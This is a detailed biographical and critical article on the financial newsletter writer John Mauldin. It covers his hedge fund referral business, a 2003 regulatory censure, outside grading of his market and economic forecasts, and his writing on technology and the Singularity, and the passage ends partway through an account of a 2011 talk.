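# John Mauldin, Investment Newsletter Writer and Financial Author

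## Career and businesses, from a print shop to Mauldin Economics

John Mauldin, born in October 1949, is an American financial writer who has published *Thoughts from the Frontline*, a free weekly email on the economy and markets, since 2000. He has also sold hedge funds, run an advisory firm, co-founded the publisher Mauldin Economics and hosted an annual conference for investors. In 2011 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the hypothesised point at which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change too fast to predict. He was already interested in technological change, and had named his advisory firm Millennium Wave after a group of technological and social changes that he expected to arrive together early in the century. In *The Nature of Change*, an issue of the letter about his career, Mauldin (2003) described his passion as working out how economics,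 investment, politics and science "all come together in the future".

Investment newsletter publishers traditionally charge a subscription for forecasts or share tips, and spend much of that income on printing, postage and finding new subscribers. They can also give the newsletter away and earn money from what readers buy afterwards, whether more expensive newsletters, conference tickets or investments that pay the writer a fee. Email made this second model far cheaper, and Mauldin said in 2003 that having one reader or one million was "pretty much the same to me".

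In his case the investments were mainly hedge funds. A hedge fund is a private fund that can borrow, bet on falling prices and use other methods that most mutual funds can't. Its investors are mostly institutions and wealthy people. US regulators supervise these funds lightly, on the theory that their investors can look after themselves. An accredited investor is someone who qualifies under US securities rules as wealthy or expert enough to buy private investments. The best-known tests for an individual have been a net worth above $1 million or an income above $200,000 a year.

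### From printing to fund managers

Most of the available information about Mauldin's early career comes from the October 3, 2003 issue of his newsletter. He wrote it from memory on the eve of his 54th birthday, for readers who included his clients.

Mauldin grew up working in a small print shop, where he set type by hand. He graduated from Rice University in 1972, with an emphasis on economics, and from Southwestern Baptist Theological Seminary in 1974. He then returned to printing, running a small family business that he expanded before it was sold in 1976. He also became skilled in direct mail, or selling by post to lists of names, just as the trade was starting to use computers. Next he started a company that sold cheques through the mail. It left him free to volunteer for three years with Youth With a Mission, a missionary organisation, and to do some consulting for a newsletter publisher.

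In 1981 he returned to the cheque company, which was developing a new printer. He and his colleagues showed the prototype in 1982 at COMDEX, a large computer trade show. It was a bit-mapping printer, which builds each page out of dots, so every page can be different. Mauldin says it was the fastest of its kind in the world at the time, and that it printed 120 pages a minute and sold for $240,000, "if I remember correctly". He is the only source for these claims. The largest investor then wanted an older chief executive, and Mauldin sold his interest at a profit. He has called this his first and last venture in high technology.

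He turned next to his newsletter client, Gary North's American Bureau of Economic Research, and later bought a stake in it. An older biography, The Norris Group's *John Mauldin*, lists him as the bureau's chief executive from 1982 to 1987. Newsletter publishers then competed but also shared sales methods, since a larger market helped them all; the biggest, Howard Ruff, had 200,000 subscribers. At the bureau, Mauldin first read Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard, economists of the Austrian school, which distrusts central banks and state direction of the economy. He also helped many subscribers enter the lotteries for cellular telephone licences, and his own partnerships won a few. His later business likewise turned readers who trusted a newsletter into customers for something else.

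Mauldin soon concluded that managing money paid better than writing about it. In the late 1980s he formed a partnership with Gary Halbert of ProFutures, an Austin, Texas, firm. They "managed managers", as he puts it, by picking commodity funds, hedge funds and market timers (managers who move in and out of the market on signals) and placing clients' money with them. The *IAPD Report*, the Securities and Exchange Commission's public file on him as an investment adviser, lists his registration with ProFutures from August 1989 to October 1998. He says he sold out to Halbert in 1999, which is consistent with the file because an owner can give up a sales registration before selling his shares.

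He then tried to time markets himself, using a system based on indicators of money flowing in and out of the market. He bought it from its retired inventor after paying for an independent check of its record. He could trade his own money calmly but found it very hard to trade a client's. The worry, he wrote, "bordered on obsessive", and he sent the client's money back. His temperament was unsuited to the work, but it is unclear whether the system worked because he does not give the returns. He went back to finding and representing other managers.

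### The letter and its readers

Mauldin's accounts of how the letter started differ on the date and the size of the mailing list. In 2003 he wrote that he had put it on the internet in late 2000 with "a thousand or so subscribers". In *The Rewards of Lazy Investing* (2004), he dated the first mailing to August 2000 and counted a few thousand addresses, collected from readers and clients. In *25 Years and Counting* (August 2024), he gave 2,000 addresses, collected from 40,000 readers of an earlier print newsletter. August 2000 is probably right, because it fits his later count. In July 2026, in a letter reprinted by HoweStreet, *Economic Anomalies* (2026), he was a month short of starting his 27th year. He cannot determine the size of the list from the archive, because he lost the first issues and the surviving ones begin in January 2001.

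The discrepancy is small, and there is no obvious motive for it. The figure of 40,000 print readers is more useful, because it means he already had an audience when he started.

In his 2024 account, the list grew to 6,000 names by the next year, then to 25,000, 100,000, and "at one point" well over a million. He had already reported in October 2003 that his publisher sent the letter to a million people each week. Publicity has repeated the figure ever since, and the biography that HoweStreet printed in July 2026 still says over a million readers turn to him weekly. The figure is a publisher's unaudited claim, and Mauldin's use of the past tense in 2024 suggests the list may have since shrunk. Many recipients may also never open the email.

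### How a free letter brought in business

Mauldin enjoyed the writing, and he hoped from the start that it would bring him "a few leads for new business". By early 2002 it had brought more leads than his small firm could handle. He did not want to hire a sales force, which would have taken him away from reading and writing, so he made agreements with other firms.

Readers gave an email address and received Mauldin's free letter. He pointed those interested in hedge funds to a second free letter on private offerings, which was open only to accredited investors who had been approved. In a later version, the Mauldin Circle, readers registered and waited at least 30 days before receiving material, probably because hedge funds had to offer their shares privately and could not advertise to strangers. A partner firm then sold the funds and shared the work of checking them. If a reader invested,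 the fund could pay the partner part of its fees, and the partner passed on a share.

According to an old disclosure on Harvest, an investment research website, the partners passed on one third of their fees from readers' investments to Millennium Wave Securities. This was Mauldin's broker-dealer (a firm licensed to sell securities), and it shared a business name with his advisory firm, Millennium Wave Advisors. To use invented figures, if a reader put $500,000 into a fund that paid the partner 1% a year, the partner would collect $5,000 a year and pass on about $1,670. The partners included Altegris Investments in California and Absolute Return Partners in London. Mauldin has been a director and shareholder of the London firm since 2009, according to the SEC file.

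Mauldin had a clear conflict of interest because he earned more when readers acted on his advice, whether or not it was good. According to the Harvest disclosure, he and his partners recommended only products on which they had negotiated a fee, so they would not have recommended a low-cost fund that paid no referral fees, however good it was. His published opinions also matched his financial interests. In 2003 he expected poor years for shares, considered hedge funds a good refuge, and testified to Congress that everyone should have access to them. He had worked with managers of such funds since the 1980s and may well have believed all of this, but readers could not easily tell his analysis from his sales pitch.

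### The 2003 censure and the disclosures since

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), then the brokerage industry's regulator and since absorbed into FINRA, censured Mauldin and fined him $35,000 over newsletters recommending hedge funds (NASD, 2003). It found that he had given inadequate warnings of risk, made an unwarranted projection of future performance and wrongly told readers that a hedge fund would be subject to NASD inspection. It also found that he had failed to name the firm with which he was affiliated or fully disclose what he would receive for referring customers. For six months he had to file sales literature with the regulator ten days before using it. Mauldin consented to the findings without admitting or denying them.

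In a related case, ThinkAdvisor's *NASD Fines Altegris* (2003) reported that NASD fined Altegris $175,000 in April 2003 over 26 pieces of hedge fund sales material. Two were research reports by a representative of another firm, who described a speculative fund with a short history as "an ideal fund for conservative investors" in one and wrote in the other that returns of 12% to 14% a year were likely for the next four to five years. ThinkAdvisor does not name the representative, but it was probably Mauldin, because the details closely match the findings against him. Jon Sundt, the president of Altegris, answered that customers had also received offering documents, and that the regulator wanted every piece of sales literature to meet its risk standards by itself. His reply is fair on the missing warnings but does not address the undisclosed referral pay.

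Mauldin's disclosures at first improved. In October 2003 he told readers that he shared income with the firms to which he sent them, and he named his broker-dealer, though he did not mention the censure. The Harvest text also gave the partners' names and the one-third share. The current wording is vaguer. Mauldin Economics' *Important Disclosures* states that he will receive part of any commissions or fund fees from "certain Vendors" mentioned in the letter, but does not specify which vendors or how much. The publisher also promises on its home page that its research is "100% unbiased and independent". The disclosure deserves more weight than that promise.

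The SEC file shows that Mauldin was registered with an adviser, Mauldin Solutions, from 1999 to July 2018, and with a broker-dealer, Mauldin Securities, from 2004 to October 2022. The Millennium Wave names do not appear among the registrations, but these are most likely the same two firms under later names, since the roles and dates fit. Wealthminder's *Mauldin Solutions, LLC*, a directory entry, lists zero assets under management for the adviser and includes selecting other advisers among its services, as one would expect of a referral business. Mauldin moved his adviser registration to CMG Capital Management Group in 2018 and then, in December 2023, to Hightower Advisors, a Chicago firm where he works in business development. He no longer holds a broker's registration, and the 2003 case is the only disciplinary event on his file.

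### Mauldin Economics and the conference

Mauldin founded Mauldin Economics in February 2012, according to the SEC file. The company's legal name is now ME Research. Ed D'Agostino, a business consultant, helped him write the business plan early that year and then joined the company, according to VoiceAmerica's *Ed D’Agostino*. The third partner, Olivier Garret, is chief executive. Mauldin is a director and reports spending 10 to 15 hours a week on the firm.

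Mauldin Economics also uses the free letter to sell subscriptions, and anyone who signs up agrees to receive marketing emails. *Over My Shoulder*, which the company says has over 7,500 members, shares outside research that Mauldin and the analyst Patrick Watson select. *Macro Advantage*, under D'Agostino, offers a portfolio built on large economic trends. *Yield Shark* covers dividend-paying shares, and *Transformative Age* covers longevity and biotechnology companies. Subscription income removes one conflict of interest, because the publisher need not take fees from the investments it discusses, but it creates a milder one, because the letter now advertises its author's other products. Mauldin wrote the only "subscriber comment" praising *Macro Advantage* on the company's page about him, *John Mauldin*.

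The Strategic Investment Conference is older than the publisher and grew out of the hedge fund business. Mauldin hosted the first one with Altegris in La Jolla, California. Altegris (2012) called the May 2012 meeting the ninth annual one, which puts the first in 2004. More than 400 professional and qualified individual investors attended the 2012 meeting, where speakers included Mohamed El-Erian, then head of the bond manager PIMCO, and Jeffrey Gundlach of DoubleLine Capital. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *John Mauldin*, a biography from those years, describes the conference as an event for accredited investors, who could legally buy the investments Altegris sold.

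The speakers have mostly been economists, fund managers and writers on world affairs. The company lists the historian Niall Ferguson, the former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the economist Lacy Hunt among past speakers. At least one edition had technology as its theme. *Investing in a Transformational World*, which included the invitation to it, appeared on The Kurzweil Library, a site devoted to the ideas of the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

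Mauldin and D'Agostino moved the conference online in 2020 and kept it there. It now reaches over 5,000 investors, according to Mauldin Economics' *Strategic Investment Conference*. Ticket holders can ask questions during the sessions and get recordings afterwards, and financial advisers can earn continuing-education credits. The 2026 conference ran over five days in May under the title "The Global Reorder". Mauldin (2026), in *WWWD?*, promised more than 35 speakers and seven panels, ending with a talk by the economist Tyler Cowen on how the world will change in the next 20 years.

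Mauldin also co-owns Lifespan Edge, a chain of longevity clinics, with the physician Michael Roizen and other investors and employees. He tells readers that the publisher has no stake in it. The clinics offer therapeutic plasma exchange, which filters out a patient's blood plasma and replaces it with an albumin solution. The procedure is an established treatment for some autoimmune and neurological diseases. Lifespan Edge claims further benefits, citing "emerging research" that it may improve cognition, immune function and resilience in ageing people.

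## Economic forecasts and books, and how they turned out

For most of his newsletter's run, Mauldin has forecast slow U.S. economic growth and poor returns from U.S. stocks. His growth forecasts have been far more accurate than his stock forecasts.

### Recessions and the Muddle Through Economy

Mauldin has long said that in late 2000 he warned of a recession, after short-term interest rates rose above long-term ones. Such an inversion has come before most US recessions. The first issues of his newsletter are lost, so nobody can check his wording. A recession did follow, lasting from March to November 2001 according to the National Bureau of Economic Research, whose committee dates US recessions.

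His advice on shares was less consistent than he later remembered. In March 2002 he referred to the "timid souls" who had gone to the sidelines with him "in the fall of 2000", according to CXO Advisory, a research firm that collected and graded his market calls. Yet on January 5, 2001 he was "still long" (he owned shares) because he was following his trading system. On February 2 he thought it was not a bad time to invest more. He turned bearish in mid-March, as the recession was starting. He may have kept his own trading separate from his long-term advice, which would explain some of the inconsistency.

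Soon afterwards he predicted a Muddle Through Economy, his name for one that grows slowly, at about 2% a year, without collapsing. US growth had averaged more than 3% for decades, and people constantly told him he was too bearish. *Divergent Data* (Mauldin, 2026) puts growth at 1.9% a year for the decade ending in 2010. He made much the same forecast for the next decade, when growth averaged 2.4%. Data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the government agency that compiles GDP, match both figures to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

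He deserves credit for forecasting the average, but growth was not steady. The economy grew by about 3% a year from 2003 to 2006, then shrank by about 4% in the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, the worst since the 1930s. Anyone who planned for ten years of steady 2% growth would have underestimated growth in the middle of the decade and greatly overestimated it near the end.

In January 2007, Mauldin forecast a recession for that year, and one began in December. He also forecast several that did not occur. In October 2002 he expected one in the second half of 2003, but growth was strong in that period. In October 2009 he "firmly" believed that a second recession would come within 18 months, and in August 2011 he thought the country was heading into one. The next US recession began in 2020, with the pandemic.

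He still expects slow growth. The economy grew by 2.2% in 2025, which he called "a very Muddle Through year", and he thinks the country will be lucky to average 2% for the rest of the decade.

### *Bull's Eye Investing* and the secular bear market

*Bull's Eye Investing* (2004) established Mauldin's newsletter, by his own account. Mauldin (2004) reported in *A Mass of Alpha* that the book reached number 10 on the *New York Times* business best-seller list. Its main claim was that US shares had entered a secular bear market, a period of many years in which share valuations trend downward, even if prices sometimes rally.

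The usual measure of valuation is the price-earnings ratio, or P/E, the price of a share divided by a year's profit per share. Mauldin (2004), in *A Lean, Mean Reversion Machine*, attributed 80% of the market's growth from 1982 to 1999 to a rise in this ratio, from single digits to about 32. Investors were paying more for each dollar of profit. If the ratio fell back to its average, it would hold down returns for years, even while profits grew. He therefore measured the cycle by valuation. A rise in prices could be only a rally, but at a P/E of around 10 to 12 he would consider shares cheap enough to start buying.

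In the same letter, Mauldin worked through a seven-year forecast by the fund manager Jeremy Grantham. Grantham started with after-inflation returns of 2.9% a year from sales growth and 2.3% from dividends. He then assumed that the P/E would fall from 22 to 16, which would subtract about 4.5% a year over the seven years, and that profit margins would fall from 7% to 6%, which would subtract another 2.1%. He put the total return at about -1.7% a year. Mauldin concluded that this was no time to make a five-year investment in an S&P 500 index fund, which holds the shares of 500 large US companies.

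That advice was good, because five years later the index was about 6% lower, before dividends, and cash would have done better. Over the full seven years, shares returned roughly 1% a year after inflation, which was better than Grantham's forecast but far below the 10% that many investors expected.

Mauldin was less successful at judging the end of the bear market. He had promised readers a chance to buy at much lower prices, which came in March 2009. On March 13, a few days after the low, he wrote that someone with a ten-year horizon could probably buy and do fine, then added, "But I wouldn't." The S&P 500 rose 54% over roughly the next year. Although stocks were cheap, he held back because valuations had not fallen as far as in earlier secular bear markets. He had followed the same rule in avoiding stocks when they were expensive.

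Mauldin then kept moving the expected end of the bear market. According to bivio's *Brief Summary of "Bull's Eye Investing" by John Mauldin*, the book dated the bear market from the third quarter of 2000 and predicted it would last another seven to ten years, until some time between about 2011 and 2014. Mauldin (2012), in *A Little Bull's Eye Investing*, a letter launching a shorter version of the book, gave it another five to six years "in terms of valuations, if not in price". By the end of 2017 the S&P 500 had nearly doubled. The forecast failed on valuations, the measure Mauldin had chosen, because the economist Robert Shiller's version of the P/E, which uses ten years of profits, had risen from about 22 to about 32.

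### The case for hedge funds

Because he expected shares to do badly for years, Mauldin told readers to seek absolute returns, meaning actual profits, rather than try to beat the market. A fund that loses 15% when the market loses 20% has beaten the market, but its investors are still 15% poorer. He told readers to compare their returns with what a money market fund would have paid. Hedge funds, which can bet on falling prices, were the natural choice for someone who believed his forecast, but *Bull's Eye Investing* also had three chapters on choosing individual shares, as he said when promoting it on the Mauldin Economics site.

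He took this case to Congress on May 22, 2003. The transcript, House Financial Services Committee's *The Long and Short of Hedge Funds* (2003), records his argument that the law let people of modest means buy technology shares, options and commodity futures, all of which could ruin them, while keeping them out of hedge funds. Investors from Botswana, he said, had better choices than those from Baton Rouge, because many funds had offshore versions with lower minimums. (He also told the committee that his letter had two million readers a week, double the number he gave his own readers that October.)

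Mauldin proposed a new kind of company that would register with one of two federal regulators. It would have to undergo a yearly independent audit and quarterly independent valuations, use an outside administrator, and disclose its strategies and risks. In return, it could advertise, charge a share of profits, use almost any strategy and, with some restrictions, accept ordinary investors. Paul Kanjorski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, disagreed, believing that only very sophisticated people with enough money to diversify should buy such funds.

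Mauldin's proposal was serious, with audits and disclosures that would have gone beyond what many hedge funds then offered. His weakest claim was that small investors could understand hedge funds as well as they understood shares. In *The Sleaziest Journalism on Earth* (Mauldin, 2004), a defence of the industry against *Forbes* magazine, he complained about the "altogether too poor level" of checking by investors, most of whom were rich or professional. He also acknowledged there that he earned his living mainly from hedge funds. Congress never created the new company. A 2012 law led regulators to let hedge funds advertise, but those that do can still sell only to accredited investors.

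He also expected the hedge fund industry to grow enormously. *Are There Too Many Hedge Funds?* (Mauldin, 2005) compared it with US mutual funds, which had grown from less than $50 billion in 1970 to almost $8 trillion. He suggested that hedge funds might grow from nearly $2 trillion to $5 trillion within ten years. In 2015 they had about $2.9 trillion, according to Hedge Fund Research's widely used count, while US mutual funds had more than $15 trillion. But his starting figure came from a broader count. Hedge Fund Research had put the industry at about $1.1 trillion in 2005, so by its count hedge funds grew roughly as fast as he predicted.

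The returns were the bigger disappointment. Warren Buffett bet on an S&P 500 index fund against five funds that each invested in many hedge funds, over the ten years from 2008. All five lost less than the index fund in the 2008 crash, as Mauldin had said such funds were meant to do. But by the end of 2017 the index fund had gained 126% and the five funds an average of about 36%. In his April 2012 letter, Mauldin recommended adding to managed futures, funds that trade commodities, currencies and other markets, and pointed readers to Altegris, which paid him referral fees. Managed futures as a group lost a little in both 2012 and 2013, while the S&P 500 returned 16% and 32%.

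### How outsiders graded his market calls

CXO Advisory graded 6,582 public forecasts of the US stock market made by 68 people between 1998 and 2012. Its final scorecard, in *Evidence-based investing research* (2026), ranks Mauldin 55th, with 39.9% of his 211 forecasts right. The average forecaster got 47.4% right.

The graders compared each forecast with what the S&P 500 did next, over the period the forecaster seemed to have in mind. They allowed for the market's usual rise. A bullish six-month call counted as wrong if the index rose only 1%, because it normally rises about 4% in that time.

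Mauldin's forecasts were right or wrong in long runs. By a count of CXO Advisory's published grades, he was right in 14 of 17 calls in 2008, but in only 1 of 19 in 2003 and 2 of 15 in 2009. He was bearish almost throughout, so he did well when the market fell and badly when it rose, and his 211 forecasts are closer to one repeated opinion than to 211 separate ones. CXO Advisory itself warns that successive forecasts by one person are often not independent, and that Mauldin is hard to grade because he equivocates and often looks many years ahead.

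The best argument in Mauldin's defence is his long horizon. His August 2004 letter gave sound five-year advice, but it counts as a miss on this scorecard because the index rose 15.7% over the following year. *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, gave long-range forecasts up to four times the weight of short-range ones, and specific forecasts twice the weight of vague ones. If Mauldin were better at long-range forecasts, his score should have risen, but it fell to 36.2% and he stayed in 55th place. This only partly tests the defence, because the paper kept CXO Advisory's original judgments of which forecasts were right.

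Mauldin claims little for forecasting. He wrote in 2004 that he could not time the market from year to year. CFA Institute's *Forecast Early and Often* (2015) reports that, at a forecasting dinner in Toronto, he called any forecast with a decimal number "laughable". In *Choose Your Own Economy* (2024), he compared much economic forecasting to the children's books in which readers choose the plot, with the economist as the hero. He prefers to describe broad trends that help people position themselves over many years. That is a reasonable aim, but from 2001 to 2011 he also made about 20 stock market predictions a year definite enough to grade.

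### *Endgame* and the arithmetic of debt

In *Just One Thing* (2005), Mauldin and a group of other investment writers each explained one idea they thought essential. He made his next major argument in *Endgame* (2011), written with Jonathan Tepper, an economic analyst. The book is about the debt supercycle, in which debt builds up over decades until lenders will no longer finance it on bearable terms. Mauldin and Tepper thought the 2008 crisis had begun the end of the cycle, as governments took on debts that households and banks could not carry. In a 2011 talk, Mauldin combined this argument with a more hopeful one about technology.

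The mechanics need only four numbers: the existing debt, the interest rate, the growth of the economy in current dollars, and the primary deficit, which is the government's deficit before interest. As an illustration, take a country with debt of 100% of GDP, interest of 5%, growth of 3% and a primary deficit of 2% of GDP. A year later its debt, as a share of GDP, is

100 × 1.05/1.03 + 2 = 103.9%.

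If nothing changes, the debt would pass 140% of GDP within ten years. To hold it at 100%, the government would need a primary surplus of about 1.9% of GDP, so it would have to raise taxes or cut spending by nearly 4% of GDP.

Each way to reduce the debt burden changes one of the four numbers, and most hurt somebody. Austerity reduces the deficit but can also slow growth, so the debt ratio improves less than planned. Inflation raises growth in current dollars, but lenders lose money until they demand higher interest. A government can also hold interest rates down at savers' expense, or default. Faster real growth is the only painless option, but governments can't produce it at will.

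The bad outcome the book described soon happened in Greece, where private lenders gave up more than half the face value of their government bonds in March 2012. This was not a daring forecast, because Greece already depended on emergency loans when the book came out. In the United States, by contrast, federal debt held by the public rose from about 65% of GDP in 2011 to about 100% in 2025, yet the interest rate on ten-year government bonds fell from more than 3% in early 2011 to about 0.5% in 2020.

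The arithmetic helps explain why there was no crisis. With interest at 2% and growth at 4%, the country in the illustration could run the same deficit for a year and end with debt of 100.1% of GDP. For most of the 2010s, the US government paid an interest rate below the economy's growth rate. Mauldin and Tepper were right that debt cannot grow faster than income forever, but investors most needed to know when lenders would lose confidence, and the formula does not show that.

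### *Code Red* and the forecasts of 2015

*Code Red* (2013), also written with Tepper, was about how central banks kept those interest rates down. The Federal Reserve held its main rate near zero from December 2008 to December 2015. It also used quantitative easing, in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds. The purchases raise bond prices, which lowers the interest that new buyers receive.

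Savers bear much of the cost. Someone with $100,000 in an account paying 0.1% earns $100 a year, while 2% inflation takes away about $2,000 of buying power. Mauldin and Tepper also expected a currency conflict. Low rates tend to weaken a country's currency and make its exports cheaper, so its trading partners have a reason to do the same. They thought Japan, with the largest debt of any rich country, would try hardest to weaken its currency, and that the yen would fall a long way.

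Savers did lose, as the book said they would. Its other forecasts took much longer to play out than a reader in 2013 would have expected. US inflation mostly stayed below the Federal Reserve's 2% target until 2021, then reached 9.1% in June 2022. The pandemic, government spending and energy prices had all contributed by then, so the rise only partly supports the book. Bonds paid modest but mostly positive returns until 2022, when the broad US bond market lost about 13%. The yen fell from about 100 to the dollar in late 2013 to 120 a year later, recovered, and then fell past 160 in 2024.

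In January 2015, Mauldin made a five-year forecast that put probabilities on several of these ideas. Larry Swedroe, a research director for a network of investment advisers, scored the forecast in *Accountability Proves the Incompetence of Market Forecasters* (Advisor Perspectives, 2020).

| Forecast for 2015 to 2019 | Mauldin's probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A major slide in the yen | 90% | It rose, from about 120 to the dollar to under 109 |
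| A European crisis as bad as the 2012 scare over Greece, with rising interest rates | 90% | Greece nearly left the euro in 2015, but the trouble did not spread and rates stayed low |
| A hard landing or recession in China | 70% | Growth slowed without either |
| A strong dollar and a series of emerging-market crises | 80% to 90% | Argentina and Turkey had currency crises in 2018, with no global shock |
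| The US secular bear market, not yet over, to end within the period | 90% | An S&P 500 fund returned 11.7% a year |

Swedroe marked all five forecasts wrong. That is a little harsh on the ones about Europe and the emerging markets, where some of what Mauldin feared did happen, but his misses on the yen and US shares were clear and expensive. Swedroe also wrongly ranked Mauldin 36th among forecasters, apparently mistaking his accuracy score of 36% for a rank.

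### Historical cycles and the Great Reset

Mauldin now expects the debt problem to reach a crisis around 2030. He calls the result, a forced restructuring of public debt, the Great Reset (unrelated to the World Economic Forum programme of the same name). In his April 2026 letter he placed it "towards the end of the decade" and expected it to be "quite disruptive", followed by recovery. He advises readers to arrange their portfolios and lives to get through it, and he acknowledges that growth from artificial intelligence might ease the debt.

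The date comes largely from writers who find long cycles in history. Neil Howe, who developed his theory with William Strauss, argues that a crisis reshapes American society about every 80 to 100 years, as generations replace each other. George Friedman, a geopolitical forecaster, sees an 80-year cycle in US institutions and a 50-year cycle in the economy, both ending this decade. Peter Turchin, who applies mathematics to history, blames unrest on falling living standards combined with too many people competing for too few elite positions. The investor Ray Dalio describes a debt cycle lasting roughly a lifetime.

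Mauldin finds it telling that such different theories point to about the same time. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these writers draw on much of the same history, above all the Depression and the Second World War. There has also been time for only about three 80-year cycles since American independence.

Mauldin once made this objection himself. In 2012 he was "suspicious" of the theory that economies repeat every 56 to 60 years, because there were too few cases to give statistical confidence, and he recalled that its followers had wrongly predicted disaster in the late 1980s. He wrote that you could not reliably use such a theory to know "where you are or when you will arrive somewhere else". He was willing to trust a cycle if it had a cause, and he could argue that debt is the cause here. Debt is a good reason to expect trouble eventually, but not to expect it in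 2030 specifically.

In April 2026 he was still writing his book and hoped that a new chief executive at his longevity clinics would give him more time for it.

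## How he came to write and speak on technology, 2003 to 2014

In the October 2003 letter about his career, Mauldin also predicted how technology would change his work. He thought he would give up typing by the end of the decade. Speech recognition was still clumsy, but he thought artificial intelligence would learn to correct its grammar and punctuation. He also looked forward to electronic "butlers", programs that would research a topic, evaluate what they found and manage his schedule. He expected wireless internet and cheap video calls to let him work from anywhere.

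Video calls came on time, but good dictation software took longer, and programs that could research a question and write up the answer didn't arrive until the 2020s.

Mauldin saw that the butlers might put him out of business. Clients had trouble finding the fund managers he represented on their own, and he wondered what would happen "to guys like me in 20 years", when good research was cheap and his clients' own butlers might find somebody better. He suspected his trade would shrink as full-service stockbroking had, leaving room only at the top, where there would be many competitors. His guess about the timing was good, since twenty years from 2003 was 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

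He also predicted that by about 2030 people would claim that artificial intelligence, nanotechnology or some other invention had abolished the business cycle, as they had claimed about the internet in the 1990s. He was being ironic, since he thought the cycle was as old as trade. Mauldin (2014) reprinted the passage in *The Wayback Machine Birthday Tour*, a collection of old letters. He said the excerpts were verbatim, but he had changed "will somehow repeal" to "will be predicted to somehow repeal", which makes the irony clearer. The reprint omits the forecasts about dictation and butlers.

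The same collection includes part of his letter of October 20, 2000, from a period otherwise missing from his archive. In it he warned of the 2001 recession but put the chance at about 40% to 50%, while noting that similar conditions had led to a recession every time for 40 years.

### The Millennium Wave

The earliest available statement of the Millennium Wave idea is a speech Mauldin gave at Accelerating Change 2004, a conference at Stanford University. Mauldin Economics' *The More Things Change* (2004) contains the text. He didn't use the name "Millennium Wave" in the speech, but his broker-dealer already used it when he sent the text to readers.

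Mauldin started from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's work on innovation. A new technology spreads slowly to the first 10% of its market, quickly to 90%, then slowly again. During the fast phase, investors build too much. Britain's first railways were so profitable that investors built too many and bankruptcies followed, but the cheap transport that remained helped new businesses grow. Mauldin expected the internet to have a similar crash, much larger than the one in 2000, and then about 20 years of steadier growth. In the following decade, the growth came without the second crash.

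His more original claim was that several of these booms would overlap for the first time in history. He expected biotechnology to take off within a few years and nanotechnology within 20 to 30, while expensive oil would force people to invent new sources of energy. He did not include artificial intelligence. He also thought that ageing populations would make government pension and health promises unaffordable, and that the new technologies would help people through the trouble. His 2011 talk followed the same outline.

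In September 2005 he began a series of letters about Ray Kurzweil's new book on the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Mauldin (2005) quoted an example from the economist James Miller. Suppose computers have doubled in power 100 times and now have a billionth of the power needed for the Singularity. If the doubling continues, they will get there in only 30 more generations, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. Someone assuming linear growth would expect it to take 100 billion more.

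The example assumes the doubling continues, which is the point in dispute. Mauldin accepted that change would accelerate over the next 20 years, but he took no position on the Singularity, which Kurzweil expected around 2045. He predicted that within a decade people could have their genome read for less than $1,000. By late 2015 a reading cost only slightly more than that.

The last letter in the series, *Aah, Brave New World* (Mauldin, 2005), was about the dangers. Mauldin worried that the rich would get life-extending treatments first, and that people with computer-assisted minds would have a large advantage over everyone else. His greatest fear was "gray goo", tiny self-copying machines that get out of control and convert everything around them into whatever they were built to make. He thought banning the research would only drive it underground. Despite his libertarian leanings, he wanted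 open laboratories, inspections, and sanctions on countries that refused to take part.

By November 2009 he was explaining the Millennium Wave by name. In the letter excerpted in The Reformed Broker's *John Mauldin on Being an Optimist and the Coming Millennium Wave* (2009), he called it "the most significant period of change in human history". He predicted that the internet would let talented people in Mumbai or Kisangani work with others anywhere, and that discoveries would spread faster. He admitted he did not know where new jobs would come from, but he was sure they would appear, as they had after 1975.

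### A week at Singularity University

Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, runs courses in Silicon Valley on fast-moving technologies. Mauldin (2010) reported on seven days in its executive programme in *Welcome To The Future*, his March 6 issue. The course cost $15,000. He joined 44 other participants from 15 countries, among them entrepreneurs, academics and government officials, plus a dozen college students. They heard lectures and visited companies for 14 or 15 hours a day.

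Artificial intelligence and robotics surprised him most. He had given up on both after decades of disappointment, and he joked that the best robot so far was a vacuum cleaner. Dan Barry, a former astronaut, changed Mauldin's mind with examples of robots that could climb stairs, walk on ice and tell a glass from the table under it. Mauldin now thought robotics could matter to the world economy in the 2020s. He expected home robots to respond to spoken orders, tidy up and help elderly people, but not to hold intellectual conversations.

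He had the order backwards, because machines could discuss economics and philosophy years before they could reliably tidy a living room. Home robots are still rare in 2026.

The "Mauldin Test" came out of a class discussion in which another participant suggested that computers might one day design their own successors. Mauldin replied that the Turing Test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, would then be the wrong measure. He proposed waiting until a computer said it no longer wished to program a smarter one, which he thought would show self-awareness and an instinct for survival. The idea is clever, but it is a poor test because a program can produce a refusal without wanting anything, and a self-aware machine might not mind being replaced.

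Mauldin was least impressed by nanotechnology. Ralph Merkle, a leading advocate of molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom, gave much the same speech Mauldin had heard ten years earlier. Mauldin thought such machines were at least two decades and hundreds of billions of dollars away. He was more hopeful about nanoscale materials such as carbon nanotubes, which already had practical uses. He was also disappointed that no cheap way of purifying water was close to market. He wanted some kind of licence for amateurs doing genetic experiments at home.

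He was less sceptical about biotechnology and repeated a prediction from Ray McCauley of Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, that reading a person's genome would cost about $100 by 2013. It still cost several thousand dollars that year. But Mauldin's own forecast of a biotech bubble in the second half of the decade was good. The Nasdaq index of biotech shares more than quadrupled between his letter and mid-2015, then lost over a third of its value by early 2016.

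### The 2011 Singularity Summit talk

Mauldin gave a talk titled "The Endgame Meets the Millennium Wave" at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2011. Everything known about the talk comes from two conference reports. A recording may exist, because the organisers put that year's videos on YouTube, according to Integral Options' *Jason Silva, Christof Koch, Jaan Tallinn* (2011). A video he sent readers that month, listed in Mauldin Economics' *Thoughts from the Frontline Archive, October 2011* (2011), shows an earlier speech about *Endgame* at his own conference.

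In the first half of the talk, Mauldin argued that government spending was a bubble about to burst, which was the argument of *Endgame*. A week before the Summit, he had told readers that Greece would probably default by the end of the year. In the second half, he predicted seven waves of change within 20 years.

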